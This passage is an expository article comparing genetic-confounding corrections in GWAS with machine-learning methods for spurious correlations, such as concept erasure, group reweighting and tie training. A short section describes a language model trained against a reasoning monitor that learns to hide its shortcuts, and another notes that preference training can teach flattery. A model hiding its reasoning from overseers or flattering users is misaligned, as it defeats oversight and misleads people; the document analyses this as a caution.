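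The random draw also happens only in families where a parent carries two different alleles, because a parent with two identical alleles always passes on the same one. *Causal interpretations of family GWAS in the presence of heterogeneous effects* (Veller, Przeworski and Coop, 2024) shows that a family study therefore estimates the average effect among children whose parents carry two different alleles. If an allele has a larger effect in people who eat a lot of salt, and such parents are more common in regions with salty diets, the estimate will be too high for the population as a whole. PGSUS assumes that direct effects are the same in the sibling and GWAS samples, so it could attribute a real difference in those effects to confounding.

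The problem is harder for a whole score because each family has a different set of SNPs at which the parents' alleles differ. Veller and colleagues conclude that the relationship between score and trait within families need not equal the average causal effect in any definable group of families. They still expect the resulting biases to be smaller than those from confounding in an ordinary GWAS. Edited texts have a similar limitation. The results apply only to examples from which an editor can remove the pattern without changing the answer, and a classifier may behave differently on the rest.

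## Adjusting for the main axes of variation

Large family datasets are scarce, so most GWAS use unrelated people and adjust for ancestry statistically. The usual method treats the first few principal components as a measure of each person's ancestry and removes the variation they explain. Machine-learning researchers do something similar when they delete a direction from a network's activations.

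### Principal components as covariates

To adjust a GWAS, researchers calculate each person's position along the first k components and add those positions to the regression:

y = βx + γ₁u₁ + γ₂u₂ + … + γₖuₖ + e

Each of y, x and the u terms is a list with one entry per person. The γ coefficients absorb any trait differences that follow the components. Researchers would get the same β if they first removed everything the components predict from both the trait and the allele counts, and then regressed what was left of one on what was left of the other. If each u has length 1 and all the lists have an average of 0,

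β = (xᵀPy) / (xᵀPx), where P = I − u₁u₁ᵀ − u₂u₂ᵀ − … − uₖuₖᵀ

The matrix P is a projection. It deletes the part of a list that lies along the components and leaves the rest alone.

In the earlier two-group example, an allele with no effect had a false slope of 0.44. A component that separated the groups perfectly would leave only the variation within groups, and the slope would be 0. Suppose instead that the component has a squared correlation of 0.9 with group membership. A tenth of the difference between the groups then remains in both the trait and the allele counts:

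slope = (0.1 × 0.30) / (0.32 + 0.1 × 0.36) = 0.08

In the 1,000-variant example, adjusting for the same component would reduce each false slope from 0.02 to 0.002, and the difference between the groups' average scores from 0.8 to 0.08 units. The spread of scores within each group would also shrink tenfold, so a score made only of these variants would still separate the groups by 1.8 standard deviations. A real score also contains causal variants, whose weights would stay about the same, so the false slopes would account for a much smaller share of the score.

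UK Biobank supplies 40 principal components. *Quantifying direct genetic signal captured by principal component adjustment* (Sotoudeh, Trejo and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work suggesting that about 16 of these capture real population structure. Among white British participants, the first component mainly separates people born in England from people born in Scotland, and the second separates people born in Wales from both groups.

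### Mixed models

A linear mixed model uses all the components at once. It treats g, the combined effect of a person's other SNPs, as a random quantity that tends to be similar in people with similar DNA:

y = βx + g + e, with Var(g) = aK and Var(e) = bI

K is the relatedness matrix. Its entry for two people is the average product of their standardised genotypes across all SNPs, so it is high for relatives and for people with similar ancestry. Researchers estimate a, the genetic variance, and b, the remaining variance, from the data.

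The principal components are the leading eigenvectors of K, and each has an eigenvalue λ that measures how much people vary along it. Both methods, and the unadjusted regression, are therefore versions of one formula:

β = Σₖ wₖ(uₖᵀx)(uₖᵀy) / Σₖ wₖ(uₖᵀx)²

The sum runs over every eigenvector, and only the weights w differ.

| Method | Weight on each axis |
|---|---|
| No adjustment | 1 for every axis |
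| Principal components | 0 for the first few axes, 1 for the rest |
| Mixed model | 1 / (aλ + b) |

Suppose a and b are both 0.5. An ordinary axis with λ = 1 gets a weight of 1, and a major axis of ancestry with λ = 99 gets a weight of 0.02. The mixed model nearly removes the major axis, whereas the component adjustment removes it completely. The mixed model also reduces the weight of many smaller axes that the component adjustment leaves unchanged, including those created by relatives in the sample.

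The weight depends on how much people's DNA varies along an axis, not on how much their environment does. A very large environmental difference could therefore cause some bias even at a weight of 0.02, which is one argument for using both methods together. Sotoudeh and colleagues note that the combination can also be redundant or add noise. If K includes a SNP, g can absorb part of that SNP's own effect, so researchers often leave the SNP's whole chromosome out of K.

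### The LD score regression intercept

Geneticists often use LD score regression, which came up earlier in the dispute over height, to check how much confounding remains. Bulik-Sullivan, Loh and colleagues introduced it in 2015. For each SNP, it takes the GWAS test statistic χ², which is the square of the estimated effect divided by its standard error. The expected value is

expected χ² = 1 + Nc + (Nh² / M) × ℓ

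N is the number of people, M the number of SNPs, h² the heritability, and c the inflation that confounding adds per person. The SNP's LD score, ℓ, is the sum of its squared correlations with nearby SNPs. True genetic effects make χ² rise with ℓ, whereas the method assumes that confounding raises χ² equally for all SNPs. Researchers fit a line of χ² against ℓ, and its intercept, 1 + Nc, should be 1 if there is no confounding.

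For example, in a study with 100,000 people, a million SNPs and a heritability of 0.5, each unit of LD score adds 0.05 to the expected χ². If the average χ² is 2.2 for SNPs with an LD score of 20 and 6.2 for SNPs with a score of 100, the line through those points has an intercept of 1.2. Since the intercept grows with the sample size, researchers also report the share of the inflation that it accounts for, called the ratio. If the average SNP has an LD score of 100, the ratio is (1.2 − 1) / (6.2 − 1), or about 4%.

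An intercept near 1 doesn't rule out confounding. As the height studies showed, allele frequencies differ more between populations in regions of the genome where linkage disequilibrium is strong. Some confounding therefore raises the slope of the regression line instead of its intercept, and looks like heritability.

### Structure that the components miss

Adjustment can only remove differences that the components capture. Zaidi and Mathieson tested this in *Demographic history mediates the effect of stratification on polygenic scores* by simulating 9,000 people across a grid of 36 regions, with about as much genetic difference between regions as in Britain. In one version the regions had always been partly separate, and in the other they had formed from a single population 100 generations earlier. The trait had no genetic basis, and the environmental effect on it either changed smoothly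 from north to south or was higher in one region.

They adjusted each GWAS for 100 components, calculated from either common variants (frequencies above 5%) or rare ones (two to four copies in the whole sample). When the structure was recent and the environment smooth, only the components from rare variants removed the false associations. Most common variants are older than the split, and their frequencies had changed too little in 100 generations to indicate where people lived. Rare variants tend to be recent mutations that have not spread far. The 100 common-variant components explained only 3% of the variance in the first rare-variant component when the structure was recent, compared with 50% when it was old.

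Neither set of components fully corrected for an environmental effect confined to one region, however old the population structure was, because a weighted sum of smooth gradients cannot easily reproduce a sharp local difference. The remaining confounding mainly affected rare variants concentrated in that region, so it inflated only the most extreme test statistics and left the median, which standard checks use, almost unchanged. Mixed models had the same weaknesses in these simulations.

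Zaidi and Mathieson then simulated a heritable trait and built polygenic scores from the most significant SNP in each stretch of DNA. Even after they adjusted for 100 common-variant components, the errors in the scores correlated with the environment. Picking the most significant SNP tends to favour variants whose frequencies happen to correlate with the environment, so the errors were small when the scores used the true causal variants instead.

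A more realistic version, modelled on England and Wales, showed that uneven sampling also matters. Rare-variant components worked for a smooth environment except in Cornwall, where the simulated sample had 17 people instead of the 250 that even sampling would have given. Even sampling removed the bias. In this version, using both kinds of component worked better than using either alone.

A study that only compares polygenic scores between groups or along a gradient may not need to correct for every axis of variation. *Testing for differences in polygenic scores in the presence of confounding* shows that confounding can bias each comparison, such as north against south, along only one axis in the GWAS sample. Researchers estimate that axis by measuring how strongly each SNP differs along the comparison in the new sample, then calculating how closely each GWAS participant's genotype matches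 that pattern. Including these values as a covariate in the GWAS protects the comparison even if the confounder is unknown. The scores may still be biased along other axes, and the protection weakens if there are too few SNPs to estimate the axis accurately.

### A better intercept without a better score

Kelly and colleagues used real data to test whether adjustment helped scores keep their accuracy between siblings. They repeated their UK Biobank analysis with up to 16 components, and then with 16 components and a mixed model. As they added components, the LD score regression intercept fell for most traits, and it fell furthest for education, which had started with the highest intercept. The table gives the within-pair attenuation, which is the share of above-chance accuracy that each score lost between siblings.

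| Trait | No adjustment | 16 components | 16 components and mixed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coronary artery disease | 48.1% | 35.9% | 35.5% |
| Type 2 diabetes | 33.5% | 22.7% | 24.5% |
| Breast cancer | 39.6% | 31.5% | 14.8% |
| Prostate cancer | −24.0% | −6.1% | −22.2% |
| Education | 64.3% | 60.3% | 61.0% |

Attenuation fell for four of the five traits, but it rose and fell as the number of components increased. Across all traits and score sizes, Kelly and colleagues found no sign that the method of adjustment changed the gap in accuracy between sibling pairs and unrelated pairs (p = 0.996).

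With 3,756 pairs of each kind, each of those attenuation figures has a standard error of about 12 percentage points, so the large fall for heart disease is less certain than it looks. Some of that error cancels when researchers test the same pairs before and after adjustment. There was also limited room for improvement, because a weak score made entirely of direct effects would lose up to about 29% between siblings, and the adjusted scores for heart disease and diabetes were already near that level.

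Education is harder to interpret, because adjusting for the components lowered its intercept a lot but hardly changed its attenuation. The adjustment isn't designed to remove parental influence or assortative mating, and the components may also have missed recent or local structure. Either way, the lower intercept was not good evidence that the score depended more on direct genetic effects.

### Whether adjustment removes real genetic effects

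Adjustment could also remove too much. If causal alleles happen to be more common in Scotland, adjusting for a component that separates Scotland from England will remove some of their effect.

Sotoudeh and colleagues measured this in 38,738 white British participants who had a parent or sibling in UK Biobank. Siblings inherit different alleles, so their positions along each component differ slightly. The researchers predicted nine traits from each person's own 40 components while holding constant the average of their parents' components, which they inferred from relatives where necessary. Any remaining association should reflect direct genetic effects.

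People's own components slightly improved prediction for all nine traits. The first component increased R² for height by 0.99%, and the largest increase from any single component was 1.64%, for cigarettes smoked per day. For body mass index, birth weight and depression, the first component predicted the trait among unrelated people but not within families, which suggests confounding.

The loss of real signal made little practical difference. Adding all 40 components to the within-family models did not significantly change the estimated effect of the polygenic score for any trait. This supports routine adjustment in samples like UK Biobank. Adjustment could remove more real signal in more diverse samples, where causal alleles may differ more in frequency along the main components, as those for skin pigmentation do.

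### The deconfounder

*The Blessings of Multiple Causes* (Wang and Blei, 2019) extended the geneticists' approach to other problems with many possible causes, such as estimating how much each actor adds to a film's earnings. Its method, the deconfounder, has three steps.

1. Fit a model in which a few hidden factors explain why some causes tend to occur together. Principal components are one such model.
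2. Check the model on held-out data. Once the factors are known, the causes should no longer be related.
3. Use each case's estimated factors as a substitute for the unmeasured confounders, and adjust for them.

A confounder that affects many causes makes them correlate, so it leaves a trace in the data even if nobody measured it. The method assumes that no confounder affects only one cause, since that would leave no such trace. Blanc and Berg, in *Polygenic Scores*, a commentary on Zaidi and Mathieson's simulations, cite this work as part of the theoretical case for controlling for genetic structure when the environment is unknown. The environment that affected a single region nearly breaks the assumption, because it biased only a few rare variants.

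D'Amour (2019) objected that if the causes don't fully determine the hidden factor, different combinations of causal effects and confounding can fit the same data. If the causes do determine it, researchers can't vary the factor while holding the causes constant. The same limit applies to ancestry calculated from genotypes. Puli and colleagues illustrate this limit with an outcome equal to z + h, where z is the confounder's contribution and h is a causal contribution from the inputs. If z always equals h, a regression can find only that the two coefficients add up to 2, so it might return 1 and 1, or 0 and 2.

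Ogburn, Shpitser and Tchetgen Tchetgen published counterexamples in which they said the deconfounder failed to control for confounders that affect several causes. Wang and Blei replied in 2020 that the counterexamples violated the method's assumptions, and they restated those assumptions more precisely. They also stressed that their theory covers only some effects, such as the effect of a few causes when the many others are enough to determine the hidden factor. A GWAS does something close to this when it tests one SNP and uses the rest to measure ancestry.

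Grimmer, Knox and Stewart (2023) questioned whether the extra step helps. They proved that when the causes determine the hidden factors, an ordinary regression on all the causes also gives the right answer with enough data. In repeated analyses, the deconfounder did not consistently do better than that regression. In the film data, the deconfounder attributed $15.5 billion in earnings to the comics writer Stan Lee's brief appearances. Component adjustment may still be useful in genetics, where most SNPs have tiny effects and ancestry affects many of them. But the objections show that the method depends on such facts, and that a model fitted to the correlations among inputs can't confirm them.

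### Removing a direction from a network

Those facts don't carry over easily to a trained network. Training strengthens activations that help separate the classes, so the first principal components of a classifier's last layer often correlate with the correct label. Removing them could destroy the classifier's accuracy. Researchers therefore usually label the unwanted attribute, such as the hospital an X-ray came from, then look for the direction that predicts it and remove that direction. They call this concept erasure.

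The simplest version uses the same kind of projection as component adjustment, applied to the activations for one input instead of a list of people. If v is a direction of length 1 and h is the list of activations,

h′ = h − (v · h)v

Suppose a layer has two activations and the hospital direction is v = (0.8, 0.6). An X-ray with activations (2, 1) has a hospital reading of 0.8 × 2 + 0.6 × 1 = 2.2. Subtracting 2.2 × (0.8, 0.6) from the activations leaves (0.24, −0.32), which has a hospital reading of 0.8 × 0.24 − 0.6 × 0.32 = 0.

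Now suppose that disease changes the activations along (0, 1). The cosine of the angle between this direction and the hospital direction is 0.6. The projection changes the disease direction to (−0.48, 0.64) and reduces its squared length from 1 to 0.64. In general, a direction whose cosine with the removed direction is ρ keeps 1 − ρ² of its squared length, a result that Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026) use in *Hidden, Not Deleted*. If the two directions are the same or exactly opposite, nothing is left.

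A slanted projection can remove the hospital direction and keep the disease direction intact, but it enlarges some other activations by a factor of at least 1 / √(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the cosine between the two directions. This factor is 1.25 when the cosine is 0.6 but about 7 when it is 0.99, so small irrelevant differences can become large. Samanta and colleagues also tested the extreme case in small networks that stored two features in opposite directions. Erasing one feature more than doubled the error in reconstructing the other.

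The main methods differ in how they choose what to remove.

- Iterative nullspace projection trains a linear classifier to predict the attribute, deletes the direction it used, and trains another on what remains. It repeats this until the attribute is hard to predict. Each round may remove useful information as well.
- LEACE, which Belrose and colleagues introduced in 2023, calculates the answer in one step. It rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction and are uncorrelated, removes the direction that covaries with the attribute, and reverses the rescaling. Of all the linear corrections that make the average activations equal with and without the attribute, it changes the activations least.
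- Adversarial training adds a second network that tries to predict the attribute from the activations. The main network learns its task while also learning to make the second network fail. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, note that such training is difficult and the removal often incomplete.

### The cost to the useful signal

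He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, measured how much LEACE reduces performance on 19,237 chest X-rays from a New Zealand hospital. The task was to detect a collapsed lung, and the attribute to remove was the presence of a chest tube, which doctors use to treat the condition. They were concerned with privacy, but the tube is also a well-known shortcut. About 88% of the X-rays with a tube showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without one.

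LEACE forces a linear classifier's average score to be the same for patients with and without a tube. This is a problem because patients with tubes really are more likely to have a collapsed lung (0.88 versus 0.11). If a collapsed lung raises the score by d, the tube group's average should be (0.88 − 0.11) × d = 0.77d higher. To make the averages equal, the classifier has to score patients with a tube 0.77d lower than patients without one who have the same diagnosis. A patient with both a collapsed lung and a tube then scores only 0.23d above a patient with neither.

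He and colleagues therefore made a version of LEACE that removes the tube's direction separately among patients with and without a collapsed lung. This follows the rule that, in anti-causal tasks, predictions should be independent of the attribute among cases with the same label. The table gives the AUC for activations from a network trained on chest X-rays.

| Test | Original activations | LEACE | LEACE within each diagnosis |
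|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung, linear classifier | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| The same, only X-rays without a tube | 0.886 | 0.808 | 0.854 |
| Collapsed lung, small neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
| Chest tube, among patients with the same diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |

Some of the fall from 0.907 to 0.731 may be desirable, because the original classifier could use the tube. But a tube can't help to rank X-rays that don't contain one, so the fall from 0.886 to 0.808 in the second row is a loss of real information about the lungs. Erasing within each diagnosis avoided more than half of that loss and hid the tube about equally well. But this method needs examples of every combination of tube and diagnosis, and only 170 X-rays showed a tube without a collapsed lung.

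Explicitly protecting the task's signal doesn't necessarily solve the problem. SPLINCE, as *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) describes it, also requires that the activations' covariance with the task label stay the same. He and colleagues found that retrained linear classifiers performed almost identically after SPLINCE and LEACE. The two methods discard the same direction, and retraining makes up for any difference in how they treat the rest of the activations.

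How much erasing an attribute harms a classifier depends largely on how strongly the attribute is associated with the label. In tests on pairs of attributes in photographs of faces, He and colleagues found that LEACE barely reduced the performance of linear classifiers when the attributes were almost unrelated. Their alternative helped mainly when the association was strong. Akbari and colleagues similarly found that erasure did more damage as they strengthened the association in the training sample. A model is most likely to rely on a shortcut that closely follows the label, but erasing such a shortcut is also most likely to damage the useful signal.

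### What survives erasure

LEACE only prevents linear classifiers from recovering the information it erases. Suppose an activation is always 0 for X-rays from one hospital, and 1 or −1 equally often for X-rays from another. The average is 0 for both hospitals, so LEACE removes nothing, but squaring the activation identifies the hospital every time.

In He and colleagues' face photographs, linear classifiers applied after LEACE detected the erased attribute on new images with an average AUC of only 0.54 to 0.55, depending on the network that supplied the activations. Small neural networks reached 0.86 to 0.90. A check that used only linear classifiers would have suggested almost complete removal. The later layers of a network are also nonlinear, so they may be able to use what is left when researchers erase an attribute in an early layer. The risk is smaller if they erase it just before the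 final weighted sum.

A related limit is that component adjustment removes only trait differences that rise or fall steadily along the components, so a sharp local effect can survive it. Kelly and colleagues warn that nonlinear genetic predictors could exploit confounding that methods like principal components don't capture.

Nonlinear erasure has improved, but it can also remove useful information. When Akbari and colleagues tested earlier methods on text, the best of them left nonlinear classifiers 8 to 14 percentage points above chance at predicting a writer's race or the gender of a biography's subject. Their own method, Obliviator, brought the classifiers close to chance by repeatedly retraining a small network to reduce both linear and nonlinear dependence on the attribute. When they erased gender from the biography data, using profession labels to guide the process, accuracy at predicting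 professions fell only a little with activations from DeepSeek, a newer language model, but fell more with activations from the older model BERT.

Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, note that nonlinear methods have generally lacked formal guarantees. They prove that their method removes the attribute completely under certain conditions, including perfect reconstruction of the original activations, which is hard to achieve in practice. *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features* (2025) found that LEACE reliably made features harder to learn, whereas all the more complex quadratic methods it tested sometimes made them easier to learn. Further training can also rebuild a feature that was successfully removed.

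### Indicators that improve on their own

An indicator is least reliable when developers train against it. Suppose developers want a language model to stop taking shortcuts (here, unwanted ways of completing a task, not input patterns). They penalise the model whenever it mentions a shortcut in the reasoning it writes as it works. The model can avoid the penalty by no longer taking shortcuts or by no longer mentioning them.

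For example, the model might take 100 shortcuts before this training and mention 80 of them, then take 90 afterwards and mention only 20. Someone who read only the written reasoning would see a 75% drop in shortcuts, when the actual drop was 10% and the number of unmentioned shortcuts had risen from 20 to 70.

A GWAS can have a milder form of this problem. Zaidi and Mathieson suggest trying several sets of components and keeping the one that leaves the least inflation in the test statistics. This is a sensible way to choose, but the inflation is then no longer an independent check, and their simulations show that standard measures of inflation can miss a local effect. A sibling comparison that wasn't used to choose the components would be a better test. For a network, researchers can train new nonlinear classifiers to look for the erased attribute, and can also test the network on cases where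 the shortcut gives the wrong answer.

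## Retraining on data that break the spurious correlation

Adjustment and erasure both start from data in which the confounder is still correlated with the outcome. Another remedy is to fit the predictor on comparisons in which the two are uncorrelated. In genetics, this means taking a score's weights from a family-based GWAS, so that differences between families don't affect them. In machine learning, it means collecting, reweighting or creating examples so that the shortcut no longer predicts the right answer.

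### What a score gains and loses

Suppose a score is the sum of two uncorrelated parts, each with a variance of 1. One part reflects direct genetic effects, and the other reflects an environmental difference within the training population. The trait has a variance of 10, and in the training population each part has a covariance of 1 with it. Then

R² = (covariance of score and trait)² / (variance of score × variance of trait) = 2² / (2 × 10) = 0.20

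In a new population without that environmental difference, the confounded part still varies between people but predicts nothing, so R² falls to 1² / (2 × 10) = 0.05. A score made only of the direct part has an R² of 1² / (1 × 10) = 0.10 in both populations, which is half the original score's R² in the training population and twice its R² in the new one.

This example ignores changes in tagging and random error in the weights, and the random error is the main practical obstacle. It adds another part to the score that varies between people but predicts nothing. If that part has a variance of 1, the R² of the direct-only score drops to 0.05, no higher than that of the confounded score in the new population. With a variance of 3, it drops to 0.025.

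Family-based weights have larger errors because they use only the genetic variation within families. For a variant with a small effect and the same number of people in both studies,

error variance with sibling pairs / error variance with unrelated people = 4 × (1 − r)

where r is the correlation between siblings' traits. At r = 0.25 the ratio is 3, so 15,000 pairs of siblings give about the same precision as 10,000 unrelated people.

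### Family-based scores in other ancestry groups

To test whether removing the confounding helps in practice, Alemu and colleagues used Tan and colleagues' family-based estimates to build scores for 24 traits and compared them with standard scores in UK Biobank. The clearest improvement was for body mass index in people with African ancestries, where relative accuracy was 0.34 (95% confidence interval 0.23 to 0.46) for the family-based score and 0.05 (0.03 to 0.09) for the standard one. Three other comparisons favoured the family-based scores, but the differences were not statistically significant after correction for multiple testing.

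A score with higher relative accuracy isn't necessarily more accurate. At those two ratios, the family-based score for body mass index predicts better in people with African ancestries only if its R² in Europeans is more than about 15% (0.05 / 0.34) of the standard score's. The two kinds of score also differed in ways other than confounding. The family-based scores used about 1.2 million SNPs, fewer than half as many as the standard scores, and a different statistical method for sharing signal among correlated SNPs.

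For most traits, the comparison had little chance of detecting a difference. In people with African ancestries, 19 of the 24 family-based scores had an R² statistically indistinguishable from zero, as did 17 in the East Asian group and 8 in the South Asian group. Relative accuracy tended to be higher for the family-based scores, but the estimates were so noisy that the lack of a significant difference is only weak evidence that confounding had no effect.

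Zhang and Conley (2024), in *Within-Family GWAS does not Ameliorate the Decline in Prediction Accuracy across Populations*, found that scores from within-family GWAS had no better relative accuracy than scores from standard GWAS in African Americans and Latino Americans. They concluded that differences in allele frequencies and linkage disequilibrium explain almost all of the loss. This is plausible for African ancestries, where those two causes predict most of the loss, but less so for the Asian groups in UK Biobank, where they predict much less of it.

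The two studies disagree about body mass index, but Alemu and colleagues also found that the two approaches had similar relative accuracy for most traits. One strong result for one trait in one group justifies a replication, not a general switch to family-based weights. Zhang and Conley suggest using families to test scores rather than to build them. That would keep the precise weights of a large GWAS and still show how much of a score's accuracy remains within families in each population.

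### Choosing variants in one sample and weighting them in another

A compromise is to choose variants in a large ordinary GWAS and then re-estimate their effects in siblings. Zaidi and Mathieson tested this in simulations in *Demographic history mediates the effect of stratification on polygenic scores*. They took the most significant SNPs from the GWAS, re-estimated their effects in 9,000 new sibling pairs, and calculated scores for another 9,000 unrelated people.

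When the environment changed smoothly across the map, the resulting scores still correlated with it, though less than scores with the original weights did. The sibling estimates were unbiased, but the GWAS had favoured SNPs whose frequencies followed the environment, and reweighting those SNPs could not correct the bias in their selection. The remaining bias was smaller when the environmental effect was confined to one region. Bias in that case mainly involved rare variants, which the people being scored often did not carry.

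The mixed strategy predicted people's true genetic values better than using either the ordinary GWAS or the siblings for both steps. However, Zaidi and Mathieson found similar improvements in accuracy and bias when they re-estimated the effects in new unrelated people, so much of the benefit came from using a new sample. Selecting the most significant SNPs favours those whose effects were overestimated by chance in the first sample, and a new sample doesn't have the same random errors.

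### Retraining a network's last layer

Last-layer retraining follows a similar plan.

1. Train the whole network in the ordinary way.
2. Keep all the layers except the last, and discard the last layer's weights.
3. Fit new final weights on examples that the network did not see in step 1.

In a version called deep feature reweighting, step 3 uses equal numbers of examples from every group. For Waterbirds, that means as many waterbirds on land as on water, and the same for landbirds, so the background no longer predicts the label. The method takes little compute because step 3 is an ordinary regression on activations the network has already computed.

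Earlier work had reported gains from retraining even when the new examples were as unbalanced as the training set. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) found that better group balance explained the gains. Retraining greatly raised worst-group accuracy when the new examples were better balanced than the training set, but didn't improve on ordinary training when the balance was the same. They had first suspected that a network squeezes its training examples into tight clusters dominated by the majority groups, and that unseen examples escape this, but their measurements on two image datasets and two text datasets did not support the idea.

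Some versions improve the balance without group labels. Automatic feature reweighting gives each new example a weight of

weight of example i ∝ exp(−γp̂ᵢ) / nᵢ

where p̂ᵢ is the probability that the original network gives to the correct class, nᵢ is the number of new examples in that class, and γ is a setting the developer chooses. With γ = 4, an example to which the network gives a probability of 0.10 gets 30 times the weight of one in the same class at 0.95. If the network relies on the background, the low-probability examples will mostly be birds in unusual places. Mislabelled pictures also get low probabilities, however, so the method can give them large weights too. Hill and colleagues conclude that this version works mainly because it balances the groups indirectly.

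Last-layer retraining resembles the mixed strategy in genetics because the second step can only reweight what the first step supplied. Hill and colleagues note that the method depends on the network having learned the useful features as well as the spurious ones. Retraining the last layer is therefore also a quick way to check for those features. If worst-group accuracy stays low after a developer fits the last layer on plenty of balanced examples, the useful features are probably missing or too weak, and the earlier layers need more training.

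The two cases differ in how the data used in the second step affect the result. A new sample with the same confounding gave much of the benefit in the genetic simulations, but new examples with the same imbalance gave none in Hill and colleagues' experiments. Balanced examples also vary in background, so final weights that let the background influence the prediction cause errors, which the fitting reduces. In the simulation, however, siblings came from the same region, so a set of SNPs that together followed geography caused no errors in the sibling regression, and the fitting did not correct it.

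Balancing groups also doesn't give the protection that random inheritance does, because it removes only the link between the label and the recorded attribute. If one photographer took all the pictures of waterbirds, a network could still identify waterbirds by traces of that photographer's camera, even with equal numbers on land and water backgrounds.

### Reweighting groups during training

Developers can also balance the groups while they train the whole network. The simplest way is to drop examples from the larger groups, but this wastes data. With only 56 waterbirds on land, four equal groups would leave just 224 of the 4,795 Waterbirds training images. Reweighting keeps every image and multiplies its loss by

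weight = n / (G × n_g)

where n is the number of training examples, G is the number of groups, and n_g is the size of the example's own group. Each of the 56 rare images gets a weight of 4,795 / (4 × 56), or about 21.

Group distributionally robust optimisation, or Group DRO, adjusts the weights as training proceeds. Its aim is to minimise the average loss in whichever group has the highest:

minimise over θ: maximum over groups g of (average loss in g)

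At each step, the algorithm multiplies each group's weight by a number that grows with the group's current loss, rescales the weights to add up to 1, and updates the network using the weighted loss. A group with a high loss therefore counts more in later updates until its loss falls.

Both methods can fail if the network memorises the rare images, as the ordinary Waterbirds network did. The loss on those images is then close to zero, so multiplying it by 21 changes little. Sagawa and colleagues found that Group DRO worked well when they also limited memorisation by strongly penalising large weights or stopping training early.

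Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, compared five correction methods, including Group DRO and deep feature reweighting, under deliberately difficult conditions. The image datasets were small, the spurious correlation was very strong, and the validation data had the same bias as the training data. They ran each method that needs group labels twice, once with the true labels and once with labels from an automated tool. The tool clusters images by which parts influenced the classifier's decision, and it performed poorly with complex features and very small groups.

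Choosing settings was also unreliable because the validation sets contained so few minority examples. With five such images, for example, one extra correct answer raises the measured accuracy on them by 20 percentage points. Benchmarks with many minority examples in the validation data can therefore make a method look easier to use than it is.

### Adding counterfactual examples

A developer can create more images of waterbirds on land instead of giving more weight to the few already in the data. Counterfactual augmentation changes one property of an example, gives the result the correct label and adds it to the training set. If the shortcut changes and the label stays the same, each new example weakens the spurious correlation.

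Counterfactual knowledge distillation uses the classifier itself to find the changes worth making.

1. Train a classifier on the original data.
2. Use a generative model to make the smallest realistic change to an image that reverses the classifier's decision.
3. Ask a person or a more reliable model for the correct label of the changed image.
4. Add the image with that label to the training set, retrain, and repeat.

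Suppose replacing the lake behind a gull with grass changes the classifier's prediction to "landbird". The person in step 3 still labels the picture a waterbird, and retraining the classifier on that picture makes it rely less on water. If the generative model had instead turned the gull into a sparrow, the correct label would have changed too, and the new example would support how the classifier made its prediction.

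In Delzer and Bender's comparison, this method improved performance on new data most consistently, and it was the only one of the five that didn't need group labels. Bender led the 2023 paper that introduced it, so a comparison by a separate team would be valuable. The method still needs a generative model that can change one property without disturbing others, and someone who can label the altered images, which is easy for birds but may require a radiologist for X-rays.

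### Training on ties

Developers often train language models on comparisons, in which a person reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. If the preferred responses tend to be longer or more flattering, the model can learn to write at length or to flatter. Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, studied this problem in direct preference optimisation, which adjusts a language model to make preferred responses more likely relative to rejected ones.

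Their theory uses a simplified model that scores a response as a weighted sum of its features. When score differences are small, the change in the weights, θ, that training produces satisfies

Σθ = (2/β)μ

Here μ is the average difference in each feature between preferred and rejected responses, Σ describes how those differences vary together, and β is a training setting. Length will generally get a non-zero weight if preferred responses are longer on average, and it can also get one merely because differences in length correlate with differences in quality. The number of comparisons doesn't appear in the equation, so collecting more from the same source doesn't remove the spurious weight, much as a larger GWAS doesn't remove stratification.

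Tie training adds pairs of responses that are equally good but differ in their spurious attributes, and labels one response in each pair the winner at random. Suppose the model scores the longer response in a pair 2 points higher. The loss is 0.13 when the random label agrees and 2.13 when it disagrees, for an average of 1.13. A model that scored the responses equally would have a loss of 0.69 either way. Ties therefore penalise any reliance on length, but they neither penalise nor reward reliance on quality, because the two responses are equally good.

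A sibling pair keeps the confounder the same and lets the causal variants differ, while a tie keeps quality the same and lets the suspected shortcut differ. Under some simplifying assumptions, Moya and colleagues show that the share of the spurious weight that remains is at most

αλ / [αλ + (1 − α)σ²]

where α is the share of ordinary comparisons in the training data, and λ and σ² are the mean squared differences in the spurious attributes within ordinary comparisons and within ties. If a quarter of the data are ties and σ² is five times λ, at most 37.5% of the spurious weight remains. If ties differ no more than ordinary pairs do, the limit is 75%, so large contrasts are more useful.

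The team then trained a language model to choose between invented hotels. Price, distance and rating determined which hotel was better. Other attributes, such as lobby size and building age, correlated with quality in the training data but did not determine it.

| Test comparisons | Ordinary training | With ties |
|---|---|---|
| Same correlation as in training | 92.3% | 92.4% |
| Correlation removed | 74.0% | 82.9% |
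| Correlation reversed | 64.2% | 86.7% |

Training on ties greatly improved accuracy after the shift without reducing it on familiar comparisons. The tie-trained model did better when the correlation reversed than when it disappeared, although a model that still relied on the spurious attributes in the original direction should do worse. The tests may have differed in difficulty, or training on ties may have made the model rely slightly on the spurious attributes in the opposite direction.

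Some ties help more than others, because a tie whose two options the model already scores equally does not change the weights. In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) first train a model without ties, then pick the ties for which the model's scores for the two options differ most. On a new version of the hotel task with the correlation reversed, 500 ties chosen this way gave 92.1% accuracy, compared with 74.6% for 500 random ties.

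For their other task, the team added emojis to real pairs of safe and unsafe responses, usually giving more to the safe one. When the pattern reversed at test time, accuracy was 59.3% with random ties and 68.4% with selected ones, which still left the model wrong on nearly a third of the comparisons.

In both papers, the researchers controlled the attributes, so they could make ties almost exactly equal in quality. But in ordinary conversations, a longer answer often contains more information, and shortening it can make it worse. A related limit, raised in the discussion below *Tie training can make DPO RLHF trained AIs generalize better*, a post about the first paper, is that ties can't improve a model beyond the judgement used to declare the responses equal. If careful reviewers also overrate confident prose, they will call a confident weak answer and a plain good one equal, and training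 on that tie will preserve their mistake.

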